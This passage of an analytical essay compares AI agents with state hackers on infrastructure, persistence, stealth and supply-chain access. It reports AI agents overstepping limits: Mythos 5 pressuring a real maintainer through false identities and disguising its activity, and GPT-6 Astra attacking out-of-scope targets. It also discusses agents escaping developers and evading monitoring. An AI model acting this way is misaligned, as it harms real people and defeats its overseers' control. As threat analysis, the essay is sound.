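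The practice continued after the loss of this botnet. In April 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warned that hackers linked to China had moved from buying their infrastructure individually to running large covert networks of hijacked devices. Most such hackers are now believed to use these networks, according to NCSC-NZ's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes the advisory's description of them as a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable" way to connect across the internet.

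Criminals without state backing also build botnets, and AI agents could probably do much of the repetitive work of hijacking devices. It is harder to operate beyond the reach of foreign police, as the company that ran this botnet did. American and allied agencies could cut devices out of the network, but they had no police powers over a business in China. A gang in a country that cooperates with the FBI would have had to hide its staff and offices as well as its traffic.

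### What money can't rent

A state can intercept communications largely because it has authority over the companies that carry them. Criminals lack that authority, however skilled they are at hacking. According to FDD (2022), a Washington research institute, Russia used SORM, its domestic interception system, to monitor every athlete, journalist, diplomat and spectator at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi.

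Russia has no such authority abroad, so its hackers have to look for substitutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, GTG-20006, whose activity matches public reporting on the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The group, which was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. This gave it some of the access that an interception order would have provided, but only on those companies' networks and until they shut it out.

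Legal cover means that the attacker's own government permits the work. An issue of the magazine Limn on hacking attributes the growth of state hacking to both legal authority and technical capacity. It cites an NSA legal briefing for new staff that presents breaking into computers as a natural extension of intercepting telexes and other communications. For these employees, hacking a foreign ministry is an ordinary salaried job. A gang doing the same thing risks arrest by its own police unless its government tolerates it. The government can withdraw that tolerance, so the gang's protection is less secure than an intelligence officer's.

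States can also get people close to the equipment. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Almost anyone can afford the cable, but a person with physical access to the device has to plug it in. RAND's list of ways to steal an AI model includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. RAND also warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their models in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

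The size of the advantage these privileges give is hard to estimate. RAND's experts largely agreed about which digital attacks were feasible, but their opinions varied widely on physical access, wiretaps and other methods beyond ordinary hacking.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that spies were using its Claude model to break into other organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by dividing the attacks into tasks that looked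 harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review.

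These figures cover the attacks but not the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. The operators also supplied dedicated attack machines, accounts, and servers that connected Claude to standard hacking tools, most of them open-source. Klein thought that without Claude the work would have taken a team of about ten, the same number as in RAND's description of OC3.

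Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which limited how much work they could leave to it.

Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned the group's accounts as it found them. The bans ended the group's access to Claude through those accounts, but the group kept its servers and records. Its attack framework recorded the progress of each attack so that operators could resume after an interruption, and Anthropic saw signs that they had handed lasting access to other teams. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it could not tell whether the group continued with another model.

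Several outsiders doubted parts of this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces others could check. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had intervened. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

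The attribution to China also rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has not published. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and operators who mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks, more cautiously calls the group "likely China nexus". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a model from an American company, which was likely to notice them, and suspected that they wanted publicity. A simpler explanation is that they thought Claude was worth the risk, since GTG-20006 used it too.

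Beaumont and Easterly mainly question how much of the work Claude did and how new that work was. If they are right, people did more of it than Anthropic thinks, and the campaign is even weaker evidence that an AI agent can manage without human operators and their infrastructure.

### Losing access to the model

An attacker who uses a hosted model depends on a company that can monitor the attacker's activity and close the account. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Bans matter much more to long operations than to short ones. Suppose a provider has a 10% chance each day of detecting and closing an attacker's account. A 15.4-hour attack, the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, would finish before a ban about 93% of the time. A month-long operation would have a 4% chance of keeping the same account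 throughout and would use about four accounts on average.

Attackers can also steal access. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim pays for the computing, and the activity looks like the victim's. Banning the thief's own account doesn't stop him while the stolen key goes unnoticed, and he may have other keys.

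An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware avoids this problem, but he still needs relays and control servers, and police can seize his hardware if they find it. If he rents the hardware, the cloud company can close his account, though nobody can take back the model.

An agent with no human sponsor would have to get everything itself. The table compares such an agent with the two human operators.

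| Resource | Operator using a hosted model | Operator running open weights on own hardware | Agent with no human sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider can cut off access | The operator keeps a copy | The agent needs continued access or a copy of a model |
| Computing | The provider supplies it | The operator owns it | The agent must buy, steal or borrow it |
| Relays, control servers and accounts | The operator supplies them or has agents set them up | The same | The agent must obtain them without a person's money or identity |
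| State privileges | Available if the operator works for a state | The same | None |

### Agents that obtain their own resources

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) apply the Diamond Model to an agent that escapes from its developer's systems and acquires its own resources. They judge that current systems have not fully demonstrated the abilities this would require, but think the gap is closing quickly. They base this assessment on published research and 14 expert interviews, not on a test.

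They also point out that such an agent, if it used one of the most capable models, would depend on a company that could notice and stop it. These models run on computers belonging to a small number of cloud providers, and the agent would have to send each step of its reasoning through one of them. It would have difficulty avoiding this by copying the model elsewhere. RAND describes the weights of frontier models as terabytes in size, which makes their theft easier to detect, and the agent would then need computers powerful enough to run them.

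The evidence is stronger that agents can set up infrastructure when people provide the money and direction. GTG-20006 used AI workflows to choose and register web addresses, configure the servers for its phishing emails, and watch for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to improve the workflows. Another criminal group in Anthropic's report automated the opening of accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks, and saved the verified accounts for later. An unsponsored agent might manage the same tasks, but in these cases people had already chosen the goal and arranged the services the software relied on.

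The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks after Bollinger and colleagues published their paper, is closer to the unsponsored case. Nobody had told the agents to use OpenAI's package system or Hugging Face's machines in this way, so the attack is good evidence that agents can take over other people's infrastructure without instructions. But it is weak evidence that they could survive without a sponsor, because OpenAI was paying for the computing they ran on.

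An unsponsored AI agent would have one advantage over a criminal, since the police can't arrest software. But an intelligence officer whose servers go offline still has a job and can set up new ones. An agent that loses the computers it runs on stops running, and only a copy already running elsewhere could replace what was lost.

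## Persistence over months

Even an attacker with servers, accounts and a way into a network can lose all its access as soon as somebody notices, and a spy may need to go unnoticed for months or years. Several figures from tests of AI agents could be mistaken for evidence of this ability. For example, Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* repeats Anthropic's claim that by late 2025 Claude could work for more than 30 hours without help while building a messaging app, but nobody was trying to find Claude and remove it during that time.

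Four measures of time are easy to confuse:

| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human task time | How long a skilled person would need for the work | 20 hours for The Last Ones, by AISI's estimate |
| Running time | How long the agent works | About 59 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's longest run on Zero Energy |
| Access time | How long the intruder stays before anyone discovers it | At least five years for Chinese hackers in some American networks |
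| Sponsor commitment | How long someone keeps paying for the operation and directing it | Years for RAND's OC5 operations |

Suppose an intelligence service breaks into a foreign telephone company. The break-in would take a human expert 30 hours, and an AI agent does it in ten. The service wants the company's call records for the next ten years, but the company discovers the intruder after 200 days. The agent saved 20 hours at the start, but the service still has to find another way in after day 200 and keep paying people to look for one.

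### How long real intruders stay

The five-year example comes from CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory issued in February 2024 with the NSA, the FBI and several foreign partners. It describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. American investigators found signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. They concluded with high confidence that it was there mainly to prepare to disrupt essential services if the United States and China came into conflict, rather than to steal secrets.

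Once Volt Typhoon had working logins and had looked around the network, it stayed almost inactive for most of that time. It returned to the same organisations over several years to check that its access still worked and to steal passwords again, because they change. CISA believes the group copied one victim's password database from three servers over four years, and it copied another's twice in nine months. Before breaking in, the group had studied the victims' security measures, staff and normal working patterns. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen logins outside office hours, when they would have looked suspicious.

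The operation also required a sponsor willing to pay for years of work with no immediate return, in case of a future war. An equally skilled criminal gang would have little reason to do the same.

Volt Typhoon is an extreme case. For more ordinary intrusions, the best evidence is dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before the victim finds out. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average.

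The overall median of 14 days is short partly because defenders are skilled and partly because many attackers don't want to stay. Criminals who demand a ransom have to announce themselves eventually, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. The espionage figure is a better guide to how long an intruder can last when it is trying to stay hidden.

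These data also leave out undiscovered intrusions. Suppose 100 spies break into different networks, and victims find 60 of them after a median of 122 days, while the other 40 are still inside. The median for all 100 is then roughly the time it took to find the fiftieth spy, which is near the slow end of the 60 known cases and could be much longer than 122 days. Investigators can also underestimate how long the known intrusions lasted. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so the records of the first ten months of a 393-day intrusion would be gone.

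### What a time horizon measures

An AI model's time horizon is the figure people most often extrapolate to months or years. It is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Testers time people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%.

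AISI uses its narrow suite of cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, to estimate a model's 80% horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. It estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from this trend, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so the suite can't be used to measure how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

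METR's suite, which consists mainly of software tasks, ran into the same problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, considers this less impressive than it sounds because the model has to succeed only half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

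METR has since added longer tasks, and it published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they are the most recent.

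All of these numbers measure how long tasks take people. METR says a time horizon does not show how long an agent can act by itself, and notes that agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. An agent could therefore complete a week of human work after running for only a day.

Even if AI agents' time horizon reached five years of work, that would not show that an agent could do what Volt Typhoon did. A working month is about 167 hours, so four months of work, roughly Mandiant's median for espionage, is 668 hours, and five years is about 10,000. If the horizon is 40 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach four months of work in about 15 months and five years of work in less than two and a half years.

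Volt Typhoon kept its access for five years without working continuously. An operator who spent two hours a month checking on one victim would work 120 hours over five years, or three working weeks, and each visit would be a short task. Measured by hours of work, persistence might already be within reach of current models. Conversely, an agent could complete 10,000 hours' worth of human work in a few weeks and never have to stay hidden for longer than that.

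Reliability matters more in a long intrusion than in most software work, where a programmer can discard a bad attempt and run the model again. An intruder who returns monthly for five years makes 60 visits. If a single serious mistake would expose the intruder, an agent that avoids one on 99% of visits has a 55% chance of completing all 60. At 80% per visit, the chance is less than one in 600,000. No published time horizon comes close to covering an intrusion like this. In a note on the limits of the time-horizon method, a researcher at METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

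The same researcher calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks at the time were all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others, so it is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the feedback that an employee gets from a manager. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend already fails to describe real work. He reports that the length of task that models could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. His data concern research rather than hacking, but they are another reason not to extrapolate the trend by several years.

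### Staying quiet

An intruder who wants to stay for months has to avoid attracting attention. Several tests from 2026 examine this, with mixed results.

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) is based on mistakes that AI agents made while looking, with permission, for security flaws in real systems. In one case, an agent found a secret key and included it in a file it uploaded to the target. The key was replaced within hours. Dawson and Wood built 14 small web-based tasks that an agent could solve either carefully or recklessly. They ran each of eight models five times on every task, and a panel of three language models judged whether the agent had been stealthy. No model both solved the task and stayed stealthy in more than 54% of its runs.

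That 54% probably understates how stealthy an agent could be, because it counts failures to solve the task as well as failures of stealth, and nobody had told the agents to be stealthy. However, some of the agents in the original incidents had made such mistakes despite explicit instructions. The judges were also models, and Dawson and Wood had not yet checked their verdicts against those of human experts.

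Instructions didn't help much in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* either. The researchers told the attacking agent to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it set off many alerts and the defending agent easily noticed it. The researchers concluded that their results probably overstate how well the defender would do against a quieter attacker.

AISI tested agents on a copy of its own research platform, protected by the same monitoring as the real one. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' access rights, so whether an agent is detected evidently depends a great deal on the monitoring in place. The project lasted two weeks, but its purpose was to find flaws, and no agent had to keep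 its access for that long.

*BypassGym* (Yuan, 2026) reports the result most favourable to AI agents. It tested whether five inexpensive models could get a program past six commercial security products. The best model succeeded in 17 of 18 runs, although the models got past the strictest product in only 5 of 15. These results are better than Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra had barely improved at evading detection would suggest. But Yuan's agents received feedback about what the products had detected, whereas a real intruder may learn that it has been detected only when the victim shuts it out. Getting one program past one product is also a much smaller achievement than going unnoticed by a security team for months.

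*Synthetic APTs* (2026) uses a measure closer to dwell time. Its researchers had one AI model imitate five known hacking groups on two cyber ranges, and recorded the time between the attacker's first visible action and the first detection by an AI defender, but each trial was a single session. AISI also plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, where an alert could lead to action against the attacker. None of these tests requires an agent to keep its access for weeks.

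A short test can't easily substitute for a long one. For an intruder that faces the same small risk of discovery every day, the table shows the daily risk that would give it an even chance of staying undetected for 14 days, 122 days or five years.

| Daily risk of discovery | Chance of lasting one day | Chance of lasting 14 days | Chance of lasting 122 days | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
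| 4.8% | 95% | 50% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 0.57% | 99.4% | 92% | 50% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.038% | 99.96% | 99.5% | 96% | 50% |

All three intruders would almost always pass a one-day test, yet one typically lasts two weeks and another five years. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's daily risk of detection is no higher than 0.57%, testers would need about 530 one-day runs with no detections. Twelve undetected runs, the number of attempts GPT-6.2 Astra made on Zero Energy, would be compatible with a daily risk as high as 22%.

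Running 530 copies of an agent for one day each would not show whether one agent could stay hidden for 530 days, because the risk of discovery in a real network changes from day to day. It rises when the victim installs a new security product, replaces a server or hires a suspicious administrator, and the one-day runs might include none of these events. METR makes a similar point about its own tasks, that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times and does not show that anyone could complete a thousand-hour task.

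### Surviving change, remembering and waiting

Routine maintenance can shut out an intruder even if nobody is looking for one. An update may close the flaw it used, a stolen password may expire, or the company may scrap the machine where the intruder hid its software. Volt Typhoon dealt with this by stealing new passwords. The spies who use the BRICKSTORM malware put it on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that their access routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up work.

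On AISI's ranges, the network doesn't change unless the agent changes it, so the scores provide no evidence about persistence over months. The rebuilt message board and reused keys at OpenAI in July 2026 show that agents have some ability to recover from defenders' actions over about two weeks, against defenders who did not at first understand what they were dealing with.

Testers could learn more by giving an agent access to a network and then applying a year's worth of updates, password changes and equipment replacements over several days. This would measure how well the agent adapts to change, but it would reveal less about whether a human security team would become suspicious over a real year.

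A long operation also has to continue after interruptions in the attacker's own work. An AI agent relies on saved notes between runs. Over months, those notes would have to record which ways in still work, what earlier runs changed, what might already have looked suspicious, and what the sponsor wants. Keeping them accurate is the main difficulty. If they included a false password like those Claude reported in the GTG-1002 campaign, a later run might try it, and the failed login could alert the victim.

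An operation of several years would also outlast the model that began it. A newer model might be better at the work, but it would have to rely on the earlier model's notes about a network it had never seen. Human teams face the same problem when staff leave, but they can usually contact their former colleagues.

Waiting is probably the easiest part. An agent normally chooses its next action as soon as it has the result of the last one, but an operator can use ordinary scheduling software to run it only once a week. Five years of weekly visits would cost about $900 if each visit took as many tokens as an hour of expert work on The Last Ones, at GPT-6.2 Astra's average price on Zero Energy. The agent must also avoid doing more than it needs to on each visit, and *StealthBench* counts unnecessary activity as one type of failure.

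Keeping access for a long time depends on the sponsor's patience, which an AI agent does not supply. A person or organisation has to decide that the victim will still be worth watching in three years, keep paying for servers, and avoid using the access too soon. A state can do this and give the routine work to an agent. A small group could afford to run the same agent but might have no reason to wait.

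### Attacks that need only a few hours

Many attacks don't require persistence. A thief who wants one document can leave once he has it, and a saboteur who wants to damage a company today doesn't need to be there next month. Kutscher describes criminals as getting faster while spies stay longer. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass the access to partners who carry out the main attack. The median time before the partner took over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

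Speed can make up for a lack of stealth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, while the median victim in Mandiant's data took 14 days to discover an intrusion. Even if victims found a noisy agent ten times as fast, it would have more than 30 hours. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents had already downloaded private code by the time the company shut them out.

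This argument is strong for theft and immediate sabotage. Against a company where someone investigates alerts within minutes, an agent would still need to avoid detection, but only for hours. For these attacks, the lack of long tests is not a good reason to rank an AI agent below a state.

Staying inside a network for months makes sense when the target keeps producing what the attacker wants. A government that reads a rival's diplomatic messages for a year learns far more than one that steals a single day's messages. An AI agent could break in again every month instead of staying, but it would need a way in each time, and every break-in would give the victim another chance to notice.

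Preparing for a future war is a harder case. If an agent could break into a power company within a day whenever it liked, a state would have less need to keep hackers inside for five years. Zero Energy makes this easier to imagine than it was in the spring. But the state would be relying on untested access, on a day when the victims might have disconnected their systems or called in extra staff. If it wanted to disrupt ten utilities at once and its agents had an 80% chance of getting into each, it could expect to reach about eight. Its chance of reaching all ten would be only 11%, if the chances were independent. A state that already had access could check beforehand which of the ten it could still reach.

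## Insider and supply-chain access

A state might be able to disrupt ten utilities without breaking into any of them. It could pay an engineer at each one to plug in a device, or it could tamper with a controller that all ten buy from the same manufacturer.

Insider access comes from a person the victim trusts with its buildings or systems. The attacker may recruit that person with money, coerce them with blackmail, or send someone of its own to apply for a job. Supply-chain access comes from altering something the victim buys or installs, such as a computer chip or a software update. AISI's Zero Energy range tested neither kind of access. It had no employees to bribe, and AISI ran it with the internet off, as Mathur notes, so the agents couldn't reach a supplier.

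### Why tampering and spying mark the top tiers

Attackers in the lower tiers of the Defense Science Board's ranking depend on existing flaws, many of which a careful victim can fix. Better patching doesn't stop a Tier V attacker from planting a new flaw, or a Tier VI attacker from bribing an employee.

Planted flaws are also very hard to find. The Defense Science Board wrote that complex chips already had more than 2 billion transistors, and that fully testing one would take years. A doctored chip could behave normally in every test until a signal chosen by the attacker activated it. The board therefore expected defenders to depend on their own spies for warnings about particular products.

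However, attackers other than states can also tamper with equipment or have insider access. The board points out that criminals routinely fit cash machines with altered card readers, and RAND puts a lone insider at OC3, two levels below the top. Tampering is a sign of a top-tier attacker only when the target is well protected, like equipment in an embassy rather than a cash machine on a public street.

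### Four operations compared

Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen altered IBM typewriters reached the American embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. Soviet engineers had replaced a bar inside each one with a device that looked the same but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. According to the Defense Science Board, the Soviets used their unrestricted access at customs checkpoints to insert the devices. The devices also used circuit designs that the NSA had never seen. The United States found out about the operation, which it called Project GUNMAN, only because an allied intelligence service had suffered a similar attack and tipped it off. After the tip, about 25 NSA engineers worked six days a week for several months to find the devices.

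The SolarWinds operation required no physical contact with the victims' equipment. By September 2019, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas software company. They hid a backdoor in updates to its network-monitoring program, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers went further into only a small fraction of these networks, including those of nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, estimated from the amount of work involved that at least 1,000 engineers had probably taken part. That would match RAND's headcount for OC5, but nobody has confirmed the estimate.

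XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, probably under the same control, complained that the volunteer who maintained the project was too slow and should accept help. Jia Tan gradually became a trusted co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version containing a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, discovered the backdoor the next month while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached only a few test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a team.

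North Korea's remote IT workers gain access to companies by getting hired under false or stolen identities. They mainly do this to earn wages for the government, though some also steal data or extort their employers. Companies usually mail new employees a laptop, so the workers need accomplices in the company's country to receive the machines and keep them running. American prosecutors said one woman in Arizona helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. In 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

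| Operation | People | Time | Done through a screen | Needed a body, a legal identity or state power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project GUNMAN | Engineers, fitters and listeners, number unknown | About eight years | Nothing essential | Bodies to fit and service the devices; state control of customs |
| SolarWinds | A team of unknown size | At least 15 months from break-in to discovery | All the known work against the victims | Nothing physical; state power provided legal cover |
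| XZ Utils | One person or more, never identified | More than two years | Everything known | Nothing known |
| North Korean IT workers | A worker and at least one accomplice for each job | A median of 122 days before discovery, in Mandiant's cases | Applications, interviews and the job itself | A body to receive the laptop; a real person's legal identity; a state that sends and shelters the workers |

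The operations differ more in what they required than the board's tiers suggest. An AI agent can't take the place of a customs officer or sign for a laptop in person in Arizona. But software supply chains are largely made up of people who have never met. The XZ maintainer knew Jia Tan only through good work and polite emails, and a legal identity would not have helped Jia Tan.

The XZ attacker mostly supplied patient work, and the tokens for an AI agent to do such work are now cheap. If an agent did the equivalent of five hours of expert work a week on an open-source project for 28 months, it would cost about $2,100, assuming the token use seen on The Last Ones and GPT-6.2 Astra's average price on Zero Energy. An operator could run a hundred such agents, each with its own identity and project, for $210,000, well within RAND's OC3 budget. The operator would still have to keep the identities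 from being linked, and maintainers who receive many offers of help from AI agents may become slower to trust newcomers. Even so, two years of steady, useful work is no longer good evidence that a state is funding the contributor.

### An agent puts pressure on a real maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent attempted something similar to the XZ operation without anyone asking it to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation consisting of 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

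In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and pressed one of them to approve the code, using several false identities it had created. It also sent messages and files to real people. When someone objected publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

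The timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report covers about 34.5 hours, whereas Jia Tan took more than two years. The agent's identities had no history of useful work, which may be why they failed. The agent had also chosen the wrong target, apparently because it mistakenly thought the project was connected to its task. A spy who made that mistake would have exposed the operation without gaining anything. But a human operator could easily choose the target and tell the agent to be patient. AISI thinks only human vigilance prevented success in several cases. One member of the public who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

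Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not complete the task within the permitted scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet.

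AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies in October. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run partway through, after it had already gone wrong, and let the model continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). Because of where the replays started, 83% is much too high as an estimate for a fresh run.

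To find out whether the agent had thought it was in a simulation, AISI edited the summary of earlier events that the model works from to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. When AISI asked the model whether continuing would be harmful, it often agreed that it would and then continued. In its reasoning, it often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. At least with its safeguards off, Mythos 5 therefore helps an attacker more readily than the North Korean workers' helpers did.

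One other attack ran on real computers. Anthropic investigated four incidents in tests that an outside partner had built. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected it to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anyone can add a new package to such a library, so the agent didn't have to win a maintainer's trust. But the attacker has to wait for somebody to install the package, and that person may not be someone the attacker wanted to target.

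### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

After the July incident, AISI ran a simulation in which agents could attempt such attacks without reaching real people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. As in July, the cyber filters were off. GPT-6 Astra created false identities to deceive the simulated developers and posted comments that disputed accurate security reviews.

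The 29.2% success rate reflects both the model's willingness to attack and its ability to succeed. Nobody had asked for an attack, so the other 70.8% include runs in which the model never tried. If it had tried in half of all runs, its success rate when trying would have been 58%. An operator who ordered the attack might therefore succeed more than 29.2% of the time. The rate against real developers could just as easily be lower, since simulated ones don't have colleagues to consult or a reputation to protect. In July, all of the agent's approaches to real maintainers failed.

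GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. AISI warned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, but thought it might attempt the same thing outside one.

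These results weaken the case that only a large organisation can attempt a software supply-chain attack. But the SolarWinds hackers broke into a company's internal systems, altered its product and stayed hidden for more than a year. Neither the July incident nor the simulation tested all of these abilities.

### From persuasion to recruitment

The XZ attacker deceived a maintainer who thought he was accepting help, whereas a recruited insider knowingly betrays his employer.

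AI models are persuasive in controlled experiments. In a study AISI published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models, and the researchers measured how much the participants' opinions changed. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference.

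That last result suggests the same methods may not work well for recruiting spies, because recruitment depends heavily on the individual. A recruiter has to find someone with the right access and work out whether that person is in debt, resentful or frightened. The recruiter must then make contact without alarming them, ask them to commit a crime, and keep them cooperating for months while they worry about being caught. The participants in the AISI study had agreed to talk, and they risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Even an experiment that persuaded people to give away their own money would be very different from recruitment, because donors don't risk prison.

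Bribery and blackmail also depend on the target believing that the attacker can follow through. An employee considering selling a password wants to know that he will be paid, and perhaps that someone will get him out of the country if things go wrong. An intelligence service can credibly promise both. An AI agent could transfer money on its operator's behalf, but it would need a sponsor to offer an escape, and the employee might reasonably doubt that a stranger online had such a sponsor.

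An agent could instead contact far more people than a human recruiter can. Suppose it approaches all 2,000 employees of a company, one in a thousand accepts, and one in twenty reports the approach. The attacker gains two insiders, but the security team receives 100 reports and starts looking for insiders. At the same rates, a criminal who approached one person at each of 2,000 companies would also gain about two insiders, but a company that received a report would usually have no insider to find. Mass recruitment is therefore more useful to someone who will accept any victim than to a spy who needs access to one ministry. No published experiment has tested whether an AI agent can get an employee to knowingly betray an employer.

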